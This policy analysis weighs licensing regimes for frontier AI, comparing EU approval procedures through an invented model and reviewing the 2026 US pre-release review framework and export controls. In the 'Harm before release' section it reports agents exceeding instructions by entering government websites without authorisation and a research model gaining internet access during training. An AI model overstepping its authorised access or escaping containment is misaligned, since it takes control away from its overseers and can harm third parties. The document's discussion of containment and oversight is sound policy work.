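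It is uncertain how many staff a regulator would need. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, far fewer than the hundreds that Stein and colleagues envisage. Carpenter and Ezell make a comparison with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and received hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. AI would need far fewer examiners, because there are many thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers. But a regulator would compete for experts with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

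Access to information matters as much as expertise. Developers are reluctant to share details of their models, and some may not document their internal tests at all. Voluntary testing partly solves this. The James Madison Institute, which opposes a licence, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models to test before release since 2024. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme or withhold embarrassing information. A regulator with a veto can withhold approval until it has the information it needs, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

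### Harm before release

Most proposals focus on release, but several of the most serious incidents in 2026 happened earlier, while companies were training or testing their models.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring.

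A second pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

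OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

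A licence that applied only to release would have covered none of these events. Legislators could require permission earlier, as they do for medicines and aircraft. A company needs permission before it tests a medicine on people, and a prototype aircraft needs a permit to fly before its first flight. The equivalent for AI would be permission to let staff use a model for real work or connect it to outside systems.

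But neither sector's regulators control the stage that corresponds to training. Chemists can generally make a new molecule without a regulator's approval, because it will stay in the laboratory. Genetic engineering is a closer parallel, because EU law requires laboratories to notify an authority before they work with genetically modified micro-organisms, and to obtain its consent for the more dangerous classes, whether or not they plan to sell anything. The authority mainly assesses how the organisms will be contained.

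A training licence would likewise permit an activity rather than approve a product. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that it could apply to a large training run, to certain later modifications or to the operation of a large data centre. Frontier training needs so much computing power that data-centre operators can often detect it, which makes secret training difficult. Secret training will become easier if better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power.

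OpenAI's pauses can support arguments for or against licensing. The company stopped valuable work without being ordered to, which suggests that responsible developers may not need a licence. But it also decided for itself how serious the problem was and when to resume. No regulator could react within 35 seconds, so a licensing authority would do better to check beforehand that a company can stop its own systems, and to have a say in the restart.

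### One model through four procedures

Heron is an invented model. Its developer plans it in January 2027, trains it from June to September and lets staff use it from 1 October. The developer hopes to release Heron on 1 December. In February 2028, it wants to add an update that makes Heron much better at finding flaws in software.

The table adapts four existing EU procedures to Heron. It leaves out the notice and reports that the AI Act already requires.

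| Procedure | When the authority first sees Heron | What it can refuse before release | What the February update triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | After release, if it decides to check | Nothing | The company reassesses Heron itself |
| Notified body | After release, though the notified body sees Heron in October | Nothing, though the body can refuse a certificate | The notified body decides whether to approve the change |
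| Medicines-style dossier | September 2027, when the company asks to begin the staff trial | The staff trial and the release | The authority must approve a major change in advance |
| Aircraft-style involvement | January 2027, when the company submits its plan | The plan for proving safety, the staff trial and the release | The authority must approve a major change, and the company approves minor ones |

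Self-declaration would let the company keep its timetable. Its engineers would test Heron, complete the technical file in November and sign the declaration. If they had misjudged Heron's hacking ability, the authority would probably find out from an incident.

With a notified body, someone outside the company would read the file before release. But without a standard to apply, the body would have to make the same difficult judgements as a public agency, with less authority and more commercial pressure.

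Under the medicines procedure, the company would treat October and November as its trial and submit its dossier on 1 December. If the assessment took as long as the average medicine did in 2025, the decision would come on 25 January 2029, or on 27 June 2028 at the average speed of the accelerated procedure. The February update would be ready while the authority was still assessing the original, so the company would have to add new evidence to its application or hold the update back. For an approved medicine, a major change usually takes another 60 counted days.

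The aircraft procedure would start almost a year before release. In early 2027 the company and the authority would agree on which dangers to test for and what results would be acceptable. The authority could write special conditions for an unusual feature, such as Heron's ability to run for days unattended. It would see results as they arrived, so it could decide by 1 December if nothing went wrong. It would also check less of the work of a company with a good record, which would save time but repeat the risk the FAA took with Boeing.

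Suppose that Heron, like OpenAI's research model, gets onto the internet during training, in July 2027. Under the first two procedures, no outside examiner would have seen it. Under the third, the authority would know about Heron only if the company had asked for early advice. The aircraft-style authority would know the design and could refuse to let staff use the model, but it couldn't stop the training unless legislators added a separate licence for training.

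### The American review

The US government has tried to review models before release without a licensing law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Under the order, officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes this framework as voluntary and states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,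 or permitting requirement".

A voluntary review has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Coverage also depends only on a model's cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

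Ten days after the order, the government used another means of control. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify these users, so it shut both models down. An Amazon report about a way around Fable's safeguards had apparently prompted the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter limits.

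On 26 June, OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The government approved a wider launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The centre-left Center for American Progress concludes that the review is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He argues that it is in some ways worse than formal licensing, because companies don't know what makes a model too dangerous and have no proper way to appeal.

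The description fits GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited 12 days for a decision it treated as necessary, as it would under a licence. But Just Security points out that the administration could not legally have created a compulsory permit without an existing statutory power or a new law from Congress. It could use export controls to restrict models, but they were designed for another purpose. The government therefore had something like EMA's veto without EMA's published criteria, deadlines and re-examination procedure.

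The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use in testing or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters in Europe because the AI Office may want to test the same models.

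Officials can reasonably keep their hacking tests secret, because companies could train models to pass published tests and attackers might learn something useful from them. These reasons don't justify concealing who takes part, how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies are involved and what legal authority supports it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

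### Political control

These events have strengthened the oldest objection to licensing, which is that a government could use it against companies it dislikes. The James Madison Institute argues that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power, whatever its creators intended. The danger is greater for AI than for medicines because models produce text and images. Londoño expects officials to punish companies that are out of favour. The Center for American Progress imagines a government giving one political party, but not the other, early access to a powerful model before an election.

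Licensing laws can limit this power as well as create it. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked such limits. The Court required the censor to prove its case, decide quickly and allow a prompt decision by a judge. An AI law could set similar rules and require the authority to publish its reasons. The American government restricted Anthropic's models when no licensing law existed, so refusing to pass one doesn't prevent politicians from intervening.

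The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

These safeguards work best when the criteria are clear. A judge can check whether a model completed more hacking tasks than the law allows, but would struggle to review a general finding that it was "too risky". The lack of agreed endpoints is therefore a political problem as well as a scientific one, and in the EU it would make it harder to delegate powers to an agency.

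### Large companies and open models

A licence could also protect the companies that already have one from competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the American framework while open-source developers had largely been left out. Publishing the rules would solve that problem, but following them would still cost smaller developers proportionally more. For example, a €20 million assessment would add 2% to the cost of a €1 billion model and 40% to that of a €50 million one.

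Legislators could reduce the effect by licensing only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities and by lowering fees for small companies, as the EMA does. However, Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works better in an industry with few companies, because the regulator can keep track of them. If they are right, the competition these measures protect would make licensing harder to run.

This problem is hardest with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Since nobody can recall the copies, the authority's decision before release may be the only one that matters. The authority would have to test the model without its safeguards, because users can remove them by training it further.

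Many useful open models would pass such a test because they aren't capable enough to be dangerous. Refusing a licence to the most capable ones would amount to banning their open publication. Researchers and small companies would lose a model they could study and adapt, and a few large providers would gain power over everyone else.

An EU refusal also wouldn't stop people from downloading a model published in another country. It could stop European companies from selling products based on that model, which would reduce ordinary use more than deliberate misuse. According to an article quoted in a court filing from Protect Democracy (2026), the American framework "apparently excludes open weight models", which would avoid the issue. But an exemption gives companies that expect a difficult review a reason to publish their weights, the one form of release they can't reverse.

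### Speed and foreign competition

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Developers worry because a wait of more than a year, as for medicines, could outlast a model's commercial life.

A review doesn't have to take that long. The American framework allows up to 30 days, and an authority that had followed a model since the design stage would have less to read at the end. Review may not always be the cause of a delay. Beaumont reports that in September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". But the FDA's record suggests that reviewers on a short deadline may approve products they would have questioned with more time.

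Another compromise would be a provisional licence with further tests after release, but it would depend on companies finishing those tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI licence that expired automatically unless developers delivered the promised results would give them a stronger reason to finish the tests.

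Foreign competition is a weaker objection to an EU licence than to an American one, because the EU licence would apply to every model sold in Europe, wherever the developer was based. European customers could still lose out if their competitors abroad got better models months earlier. Other countries might eventually copy the rules. In medicines, for example, European regulation moved towards the stricter American standards, rather than the reverse.

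Delay can also make people less safe. A model that is good at breaking into computers is usually good at finding the flaws that need repair, so hospitals and banks would benefit from having it before criminals do. Under the American order, trusted partners can use a model to fix their systems before the public gets access. A licence could follow the same stages, with separate permission for staff, selected defenders and everyone else.
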